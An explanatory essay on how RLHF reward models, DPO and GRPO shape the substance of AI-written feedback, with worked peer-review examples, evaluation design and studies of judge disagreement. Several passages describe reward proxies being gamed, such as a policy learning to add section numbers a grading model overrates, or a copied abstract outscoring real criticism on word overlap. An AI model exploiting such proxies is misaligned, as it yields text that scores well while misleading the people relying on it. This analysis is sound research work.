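# How reward models trained on human preferences affect the substance of generated feedback and text

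## From human judgements to trained text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between texts. People read two texts written for the same request and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those picks to score new texts, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring text more often. The method suits requests for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer, including most requests for advice, explanation, criticism or fiction. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the usual procedure to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

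A reader's pick is a response to the whole text at once. It may rest on the text's substance, meaning its accurate, specific and usable content, or on its length, tone and layout. Peer review shows how far these can come apart. Imagine that a language model has written two reviews of one machine learning paper, whose authors added a memory module to a network and measured higher accuracy. One review is warm and general:

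> This is a timely and well-written paper on an important problem. The experiments are thorough and the results are convincing. The authors might expand the discussion of related work and limitations. I enjoyed reading it.

The other names a missing control experiment:

> The network with the memory module also has 20% more parameters than the baseline, so the gain may come from size alone. You could test this by adding ordinary layers to the baseline until the parameter counts match, retraining it on the same data with three random seeds, and reporting both results. If the gap closes, the main claim fails.

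Most editors would presumably prefer the specific review, because it addresses this paper in particular and suggests an experiment the authors could start the same day. The warm review would fit many other papers equally well. But the training procedure doesn't determine in advance whether the specific review would be reinforced.

### Collecting the choices

The procedure starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and the base policy is that model before it is optimised against a reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI first taught the model the question-and-answer format with about 10,000 examples, then collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and finally optimised the policy on 31,000 prompts.

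A preference judgement is one person's choice of the better of two texts written for the same request. Some interfaces offer only a choice between A and B, while others offer a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that teams usually reduce these ratings to a binary label before training, so most of the finer grading is lost.

Readers' votes can only reflect differences between the texts they are shown. The chosen text is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that the source of the rejected text determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If the base policy writes only warm, vague reviews, readers can only choose among those, and no specific review enters the data. This concern is realistic, since *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and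 Acuna, 2025) describes AI reviewing systems as prone to shallow comments and too much praise.

A preference label also doesn't record why the reader chose one review over the other. The two reviews differ in tone, length, how much work they request and whether they identify a flaw. A reader who picks the warm review may have liked its courtesy or may have thought the parameter count was a minor point, but the label is the same either way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity and points out that the fitted model has to compensate by using patterns across many similar pairs. If courtesy and good advice usually occur together in the data, the reward model has little evidence for telling them apart.

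### Fitting a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one text is preferred. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the warm review and the specific one have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers the warm one is 50%. If the warm review scores 0.5 higher, e^(−0.5) is about 0.61 and the probability is 1/1.61, or 62%. A gap of 2 raises it to 88%.

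Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the text the reader chose, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs. When the warm review scores 0.5 higher than the specific one, the loss is 0.47 if a reader picks the warm review and 0.97 if a reader picks the specific one. If 62 in 100 readers pick the warm review, training brings the gap to about 0.5, where the average loss is lowest.

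This kind of score reflects how often readers chose a text, not how much the choice mattered to them. If 62 of 100 readers choose one review over another, the formula assigns the same score gap whether all 100 saw almost no difference between the reviews, or the 62 mildly preferred the warmer one and the other 38 thought the missing control was a fatal flaw.

The score is also meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts. If a review of one paper scores 3 and a review of another scores 2, that doesn't show that the first review is better. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the ranking right. That seems correct for picking the best response from a list, but a correct ranking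 may not be enough when training also uses the size of the gaps between scores, as the usual objective does.

### The training objective

Optimisation changes the policy so that its texts score higher, while a penalty holds it near the base policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is a request, y is a text that the policy writes for it, and the average is taken over many requests and texts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over the policy's own texts, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what they want, and stronger optimisation can lead to high-scoring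 text that reads badly.

The objective has an exact solution on paper, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the base policy wrote the two reviews equally often, the warm review's reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 1. The odds become e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, so the trained policy writes the warm review 62% of the time and the specific one 38%, the same shares they received in the votes. A smaller β would raise the warm review's share further.

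The result also depends on how often the base policy already writes each kind of review. If it wrote one specific review for every thousand warm ones, and readers favoured the specific review by the same margin, training on their preferences would raise that to only 1.65 per thousand (again with β at 1).

### Selecting texts and updating the policy

Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's parameters. The policy writes N texts for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the top one. If the two reviews are the only candidates, the user always receives the warm review, whether its score is higher by 0.5 or by 0.005. Rejection sampling adds a step in which developers fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring texts. Successful versions draw 10 to 30 texts or more for each prompt.

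Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the score in terms of the ideal policy. The score equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the request and cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise directly on the preference pairs. Each step widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected text relative to the base policy. Often both texts become less probable, but the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

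Lambert judges that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, class DPO's score as an implicit reward and report that such scores generally predict preferences less well than explicit reward models do. In the example of the two reviews, votes for the warm one push the policy towards it under either method.

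Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the policy generates a group of texts for one request and the reward model scores each. A text's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes texts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with limits on the size of each change and a KL penalty. GRPO does not need the additional large model that older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) use to estimate the expected score.

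Suppose the group contains two warm reviews that score 0.5 and two specific ones that score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the warm reviews get an advantage of +1 and the specific ones get −1. A gap of 0.05 would have produced the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Every token in a review receives that review's advantage, so if one of the warm reviews happens to contain a good experimental suggestion, the suggestion becomes more probable along with the compliments.

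Taechoyotin and Acuna applied this procedure to real peer reviews. They fitted criterion weights to readers' votes on pairs of reviews, using a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. A criterion is one scored property of a text, such as criticism, praise or relevance, and its weight multiplies its score in the total reward. They then trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO, in groups of four reviews, once with the fitted weights and once with equal weights.

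Preference training is now one stage among several. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts whose answers a program can check. Training on checkable answers has since grown greatly, but a program cannot easily check whether a review has found the flaw that matters. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, though he rejects the view that this later training is superficial. It is less clear how much a review's substance changes along with its style.

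### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A score-only reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added. The model takes in the request and the text, and the added layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says this is still the standard arrangement in RLHF, but objects that one number can hide which criterion drove a judgement. If the warm review scores 0.5 higher, a developer cannot tell from the score whether tone or content made the difference.

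A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two responses this way. In *RM-R1* (2025), the model writes a rubric, or list of requirements, for chat requests, and judges answers to reasoning problems by correctness first. Given the two reviews, such a model could at least note that one identifies a confound and proposes a test for it.

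Writing out reasoning before a verdict does seem to improve accuracy. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge either immediately or after reasoning. On RM-Bench, which combines subtle differences in content with distracting differences in style, it scored 80.3 when it judged immediately and 88.2 when it reasoned first. Its averages across three benchmarks were 77.6 and 84.2, respectively. These results are hard to square with Lambert's remark that reward models that write out their reasoning tend to perform worse than the others. But reasoning can take hundreds of extra tokens per judgement, and better data may achieve much of the same accuracy, since a score-only model of the same size, trained on a very large set of annotations, averaged 83.2.

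Written reasons may also have little to do with the verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RightDiff* that a model rewarded only for correct verdicts can reach them by relying on length or formatting, then produce plausible criteria to match. They instead multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the differences the model lists match reference evidence. Their 8-billion-parameter model got 73.1% of comparisons right on the chat part of RM-Bench, compared with 69.8% for the best of the other models they compared.

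What happens to a specific review depends first on whether the judges, given their training and the question they are asked, would pick it. It also depends on what the fitted score adds to or loses from their votes, and on how optimisation and aggregation then change the text. Aggregation is the rule that combines several scores, or several people's judgements, into one reward.

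## Defining and measuring substance

To test whether training has made reviews less substantive, researchers need to choose a measure of substance before training starts. The reward cannot be that measure, because optimisation raises it by design. Choosing a measure afterwards is risky because the trained policy's reviews will differ from the base policy's in many ways, and some of those differences will look like improvements by chance.

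Substance has three parts, accuracy, specificity and usability, and each needs a test that a second person could repeat. A statement in a review is accurate if an expert who checks it against the paper agrees with it. It is specific if it depends on this paper and would be wrong or pointless in a review of most others. It is usable if the author could change or decide something because of it. "The experiments are thorough" fails the specificity test for any paper. The remark about the 20% extra parameters passes all three tests if the count is right. A policy's reviews can become more polite and better laid out without containing anything more about the paper.

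### Sentence categories for peer reviews

Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews*, developed a method for measuring thousands of reviews at once. Two researchers read 2,000 sentences from peer reviews and recorded which of eight categories each sentence fit. Four categories concern thoroughness: comments on the methods, the presentation, the results and their interpretation, and the importance of the work. The other four concern helpfulness: suggesting an improvement, giving an example to back up a comment, identifying a strength, and identifying a problem. A sentence can fit several categories or none. The team then trained a classifier for each category and ran all eight on 10,000 reviews from biomedical journals. On average, 46.7% of a review's sentences dealt with methods, 34.5% suggested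 an improvement, 16.5% identified a problem and 14.9% identified a strength.

Here is one reasonable coding of the two example reviews, as shares of their sentences:

| Category | Warm review (4 sentences) | Specific review (3 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and methods | 25% | 67% |
| Presentation and reporting | 50% | 0% |
| Results and discussion | 25% | 67% |
| Importance and relevance | 25% | 0% |
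| Suggestion and solution | 25% | 33% |
| Examples | 0% | 33% |
| Praise | 75% | 0% |
| Criticism | 0% | 33% |

The rows for praise, criticism and examples separate the reviews well, but the totals of the eight shares are close, at 2.25 for the warm review and 2.33 for the specific one. If a coder counted the remark about limitations as a criticism, the warm review would lead with 2.5. The categories record only whether a topic is present, not whether the point is right or worth making. If the two networks actually had equal parameter counts, the specific review's main objection would be wrong, but its scores would not change.

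This matters for training because Taechoyotin and Acuna built most of their reward from these shares. Severin and colleagues designed the instrument to compare groups of journals, and it looks adequate for that. The coders' agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the classifiers' estimates of how common each category is came within about 3 percentage points of the human coding. The classifiers are less reliable on single sentences. The paper gives two sets of F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms. One set averages 0.75, and the other ranges from 0.57 to 0.71, with criticism lowest. These errors partly cancel over 10,000 reviews, but reinforcement learning scores one review at a time, and in a four-sentence review one misclassified sentence changes a share by 25 percentage points.

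### Five marks of good feedback

Scoring a comment's quality, not just its topic, takes a rater who knows the subject. In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024), trained raters scored comments on school history essays from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) list the five as specific, clear and actionable, accurate, essential, and supportive in *GOODPOINT*, their paper on training a small model to write feedback on research papers.

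The first word differs slightly from the original codebook, where the first mark is "criteria-based", meaning the feedback names the standards of the genre, such as claim and evidence. The codebook counts references to the student's own sentences under clear directions instead. The newer wording is probably better for peer review, since a reviewer can mention novelty and soundness without having opened the paper. "Essential" means the comment addresses what the writer most needs to fix next. The codebook's example of a failure is advice to answer a counterargument when the essay has no clear claim yet.

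With the codebook's descriptions adapted to peer review, the two reviews score roughly as follows:

| Mark | Warm review | Specific review |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1 | 5 |
| Clear and actionable | 1 | 5 |
| Accurate | 3 | 5 |
| Essential | 1 | 5 |
| Supportive | 4 | 2 |

The warm review loses points for accuracy because "thorough" and "convincing" are wrong if a control experiment is missing. The specific review scores poorly on support because it contains no praise. That is a fault by this standard, and a training method that fixed it without changing the other four scores would be an improvement. The five scores are best kept separate because a gain in tone could hide a loss of accuracy in a single total.

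Steiss and colleagues compared feedback from experienced educators and ChatGPT on 200 essays. The educators scored higher on every measure except the criteria-based one. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but two results are still relevant to test design. The accuracy of ChatGPT's comments fell from 4.42 on weak essays to 3.31 on strong ones, so a test set without strong essays could make a policy look more accurate than it is. The widest gap between ChatGPT and the educators was on essential features (3.09 against 3.92), and the gap on accuracy was smaller (4.00 against 4.55).

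That second weakness seems to have lasted longer than the first. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where a system built on a frontier model reviewed the submissions. Across 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the system still struggled to judge which issues were significant, and its reviews were longer than readers wanted. A measure of substance that included accuracy but not the ability to prioritize issues would miss what current systems do worst.

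### Correct and relevant claims per hundred words

Much of the text people ask for is not feedback, and the criteria above fit explanations and reports poorly. A simple alternative is to split the text into single claims, have an expert judge whether each is correct and relevant, and calculate the number of claims per 100 words that pass both tests. This measure suits informative prose but would be of little use for a short story.

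The score depends mostly on the rule for relevance. The warm review makes about seven claims in 35 words: the paper is timely, it is well written, its problem is important, the experiments are thorough, the results are convincing, and the discussions of related work and of limitations could each be longer. If the control is missing, the claims about the experiments and the results are wrong. The other five may well be right, which gives 14.3 correct claims per hundred words. The specific review scores lower, with five claims in 60 words, or 8.3 per hundred. The ranking reverses if a claim counts only when the author could act on it or when it bears on whether the main result holds. Two of the warm review's claims then count (5.7 per hundred), as do all five of the specific review's (8.3 per hundred). If the claim must also not fit most other papers, none of the warm review's claims count.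 An evaluator who writes the relevance rule after seeing the outputs can therefore get almost any ranking.

Expert checking of this kind is feasible but slow. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. The separate rating for significance is worth copying because a simple count gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a fatal confound.

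### Why word overlap is a poor substitute

Nine minutes per claim is far too slow for a reward that has to score thousands of texts, so developers turn to measures that a program can compute. METEOR is one of them. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed it to compare a machine translation with a human translation of the same sentence. The program matches words in the two texts, counting identical words, words with the same stem and synonyms. Each word can match at most once. Precision P is the share of the candidate's words that have a match, recall R is the share of the reference's words that have one, and the score is

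10PR / (R + 9P) · (1 − penalty)

The penalty grows as the matched words become more scattered, and it can cut the score by at most half. If the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience" and the candidate leaves out "then", P is 1, R is 6/7, the penalty is about 0.02 and the score is 0.85. The formula puts most of its weight on recall, which suits translation because a good translation should cover everything in the sentence. Even for translation, the measure is rough for single texts. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.96 when Banerjee and Lavie compared whole translation systems on Chinese data, but only about 0.33 when they compared individual sentences.

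Taechoyotin and Acuna used METEOR to measure a review's relevance, with the manuscript itself as the reference, so a review achieves high recall by repeating as much of the manuscript as possible. For a 6,000-word paper, a review that just copies the 200-word abstract has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.033 and almost no penalty, so it scores 0.037. If 40 of the specific review's 60 words occur somewhere in the paper, its score is at most 0.007. The copied abstract scores about five times as high, even though it only repeats what the authors wrote. The specific review's criticism may even lower its score, because "ordinary layers" and "random seeds" match nothing if the authors never ran that experiment. Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a perfect score would require an excessively long review.

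Word overlap has some use as a check, because a review that shares almost no vocabulary with the paper probably isn't about it. Past a fairly low threshold, though, a higher overlap score mostly indicates that the review restates more of the paper.

### Comparing reviews before and after training

In the basic design, the base policy and the trained policy review the same papers, and the same judges score both sets of reviews on the marks fixed in advance. Judges should score each mark separately, because a general rating can hide differences between the reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts an early pilot in which ten participants gave GPT-4's reviews and human reviews identical average scores for helpfulness. That result alone doesn't show whether the reviews had the same strengths or opposite ones.

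Length needs to be considered separately, because a longer review has more room for every kind of comment. Severin and colleagues found that the median review was 185 words long in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact factors and 387 words in the highest tenth. The longer reviews had more sentences in every category, including suggestions, but a smaller share of their sentences made suggestions (30.3% against 36.9%). A before-and-after comparison should give both the number of suggestions, which indicates how much help the author received, and their share, which indicates how much reading it took to find that help.

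Another approach is to control for length by comparing equal numbers of comments. Mun and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 produced nearly the same number of comments per paper (20.9 and 20.7), while a human reviewer made about 5.7. They then drew five comments at random from each model's output for each paper. In these samples, 45.8% of GPT-5.2's comments passed a quality filter and were predicted to be ones the paper's authors would accept and act on, compared with 8.0% of Qwen3-8B's.

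Drawing comments at random ignores their order, so a review that opens with the fatal flaw is treated the same as one that lists it eighteenth, after a string of minor points. This removes the difference that "essential" is meant to capture. Taking each review's first five comments would preserve that difference. Five long comments can also contain far more words than five short ones, so a test meant to control for length should match word counts as well.

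Judges should also not know which policy produced each text. This takes more than removing the names. Steiss and colleagues hid the source of each piece of feedback and shuffled the order, but raters could usually recognise ChatGPT by its tone. Preference training may well produce a recognisable style too, and judges who like or dislike that style may score accuracy differently because of it. Having them rate single comments in plain text, mixed together from both policies, removes some of the clues. Asking them at the end to guess the source of each comment would show how well the blinding worked. Each comment needs more than one judge, since experts disagree. Taechoyotin and Acuna did none of this for their own models, which they evaluated with the reward function itself, and they say that a blinded evaluation by experts should confirm their findings.

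### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose judges see pairs of reviews, one from each policy, and choose the more substantive. If a share p of n independent comparisons favours the trained policy, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 130 comparisons and a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.25/130) = 0.086, or about 9 percentage points either way. The true share could plausibly lie between 41% and 59%. A result of 55% would not show that training had helped, and a result of 50% could not rule out a moderate loss. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 comparisons, and reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 1,070.

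The figure of 130 is realistic because Taechoyotin and Acuna tested their fitted criterion weights on that many votes, and they call their sample relatively small. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but often they are not. If ten readers each cast 13 votes, and votes by the same reader correlate at just 0.1, the 130 votes carry about as much information as 59 independent ones and the margin widens to 13 points. Adding readers and papers therefore helps more than asking the same few people for more votes.

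Larger studies have the same limit. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, trained a small model to diagnose weaknesses in papers and suggest revisions. In a blind comparison, human judges rated its output against other systems' on 200 cases. For overall quality of diagnosis, they preferred the new model to GPT-5.1 in 55.1% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The margin of error with 200 cases is about 7 points, so the two models could be equal. The judges preferred the new model to DeepReviewer-14B, an older specialised system, in 72.8% of comparisons, which is well outside the margin.

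### When one model writes the criteria and grades the result

Because expert judgements are expensive, language models now do much of the grading, and the same model often does other jobs in the same project. For *ACTREVIEW*, GPT-5.4 rewrote the training examples, wrote the rubrics, scored most of the policy's outputs against them during training, and then compared the finished model with competing models on 1,000 cases. Ma and colleagues identify this overlap as a risk, which they call judge-model coupling.

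If GPT-5.4 overrated suggestions that cite a section number, whether or not it is the right section, its rubrics would reward section numbers. The policy would learn to supply them, and GPT-5.4 would give the trained policy better grades for doing so. The scores would rise at every stage without the advice getting any better, and nothing inside the loop would expose the mistake.

Detailed criteria don't remove language models' bias towards their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether answers to programming tasks met requirements that unit tests could settle. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when an answer had failed a requirement, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass that answer if it was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. On simple instructions such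 as avoiding commas, the effect was small, and statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. On medical conversations, it shifted scores by up to 10 points and affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy, though Llama 4 Maverick was less lenient towards its own answers than towards others'.

Self-preference applies only indirectly to the policy in *ACTREVIEW*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on text that GPT-5.4 had rewritten. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges also favoured models trained on data the judges had produced. In their own tests, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

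With independent judges, researchers can estimate how much of a gain is real. GPT-5.4 preferred the new model's suggestions to DeepReviewer-14B's for actionability in 84.4% of cases, and human judges did so in 77.3%. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, humans preferred the new model in 63.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 57.0%. The gain in actionability therefore holds up with independent judges, although its size depends on who judges. On technical accuracy, both humans and GPT-5.4 rated the new model level with GPT-5.1. Ma and colleagues also had Claude repeat the grading and saw similar overall trends, so a quirk of GPT-5.4 is a less likely explanation. However, two language models can share an error, so the 200 human-judged cases are better evidence against that possibility.

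## Choosing who judges and what they are asked

Different judges may well pick different winners from the two example reviews. A machine learning researcher with the paper open can check that the two networks differ in size, but a crowdworker who sees only the reviews cannot, and may well choose by how confident or kind each one sounds.

### What an overall rating captures

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different kinds of error lower a text's overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated the ratings from the errors.

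Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material also lowered it, but far less. The regression gave no weight to four kinds of error, but these were the rarest, so it could hardly have detected any effect they had.

The method may partly explain the low weight on factual errors. The error labels came from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Noisy labels make an effect look smaller than it is. The regression also can't distinguish raters who noticed a false statement and didn't mind from those who never noticed it. This distinction matters to a developer because giving raters more time and better sources helps only with errors they miss.

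A second experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss a lot. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the three researchers checked a subset of 300 texts themselves as a stand-in for expert labels. Leaving out refusals, each group reported factual errors in this share of texts:

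| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. The main weakness is that the "expert" labels came from people with a hypothesis to test, and Hosking and colleagues concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. A blinded outside panel would have been better. But the researchers counted eleven times as many errors in the assertive texts as the crowdworkers did, and only a very strong bias could produce all of that difference.

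Assertiveness also correlated positively with overall ratings (0.68). This doesn't prove that raters reward confidence, since good answers may sound more confident. Either way, a reward model fitted to these ratings could learn the association. Hosking and colleagues offer tentative evidence that training passes it on. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, came across as more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. The two models differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

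All of these models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. That may not make the judge's job easier, because the remaining mistakes are presumably harder for a non-specialist to spot.

Judging tone may also require training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers rate replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations containing replies that the experts typically rated dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way on these conversations. The 48% figure tends to rise with the number of crowdworkers, because one is enough for a conversation to count, but the lack of any such disagreement among the experts is still striking.

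### Trained and general readers of the same texts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared trained and untrained judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The readers made 10,920 judgements in all. In some comparisons the judges chose the better-written passage, and in others they also saw the original author's passage and chose the imitation closer to its style.

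The results are odds ratios: the odds that a reader picked the AI passage divided by the odds that the reader picked the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because the second odds are the inverse of the first, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they were in the votes. For the trained readers' ratio of 0.13, the ordinary odds are √0.13, or 0.36 to 1, so they picked the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table gives each ratio with the share of votes it implies for the AI passage.

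| Question and type of AI text | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted model | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Closeness of style, prompted model | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closeness of style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

In the first row, reward models fitted to the trained readers' votes and to the general readers' votes would push the same policy in opposite directions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompted AI text would score about 1.0 below the human text on the trained readers' votes and 0.3 above it on the general readers' votes.

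The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. Their agreement was 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages and 0.58 on style, where 0 is chance. The general readers' agreement was 0.08 and 0.10, so one general reader's choice was a poor guide to another's. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to varied tastes. Carelessness probably isn't the main reason, because they required written reasons and excluded participants who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

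The trained readers' agreement doesn't prove that they were right. They came from similar programmes and had written the human passages in the comparison, so they may have been rewarding what their teachers rewarded. Any such bias wasn't simply loyalty to human writing, because when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete books of each of 30 living authors, the trained readers preferred the AI passages on both questions. Their agreement on quality also rose to 0.67. They had disliked prompted AI prose partly because of its habits, such as clichés. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between how recognisable an AI passage was to detection software and how often trained readers rejected it. After fine-tuning, that figure was about 1%, too small to tell from zero.

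The choice of judges therefore seems to matter most when the texts contain faults that only trained readers mind. If a model's writing were full of clichés, the preference data would depend heavily on who judged it. For the fine-tuned passages, both groups' preferences would have moved training in the same direction, but the general readers' would have had a stronger effect.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well, were clear or were easy to follow. One complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. The writers gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed narrative voice, imagery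 and the characters' inner lives.

Something similar could happen with feedback. The review that names the missing control is harder to read than the warm one because it assumes the reader knows what a baseline and a parameter count are. A judge who rewards ease of reading might prefer the warm review even without caring about its compliments. However, this is a guess extrapolated from fiction, where "quality" doesn't include factual accuracy.

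Majority voting can also make a group look more united than it is. The follow-up had three experts judge each pair and reports the majority vote, which favoured the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs. Only about 73% of the experts' individual judgements favoured it.

### Experts do not share one standard

Several writers doubted their own criteria once they learned which passages were AI-generated. One of the 21 interviewed admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Despite being trained, this writer had evidently judged the passages as the lay readers did.

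In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers tried to get Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reproduce each expert's scores. Before any adaptation, the model's scores exactly matched one expert's in 33.8% of cases and another's in 2.3%. These figures should have been much closer if the nine experts had shared one standard.

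The experts also filled in a questionnaire about how they scored. Adding their stated criteria to the model's information about their professional background made it less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that criteria written down after the scoring may be rationalisations. The drop could also come from the method, because they inserted the criteria by editing the model's parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model may handle long descriptions badly even when they are accurate. The result shows that written criteria were a poor substitute for examples of scoring in this set-up, but it doesn't show that the experts didn't follow their criteria.

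About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. Lin and colleagues do not report how many proposals were rescored, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. The instability is plausible, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

In a larger set of ratings, experts disagreed for reasons they could defend. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They used the same detailed rubric, with eight scores from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability, roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values under 0.40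 are usually considered poor.

The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. In 96% of cases where one psychiatrist gave a reply a 4 on this point, another gave it a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one accepted a reply that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

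Asking judges to choose between two replies would remove some of this disagreement, because a judge who scores everything a point lower still ranks the replies in the same order. But the strict psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, so that psychiatrist's standard would do little to distinguish between them. The two psychiatrists' pairwise votes would then rest on different criteria, even if they looked comparable in the data.

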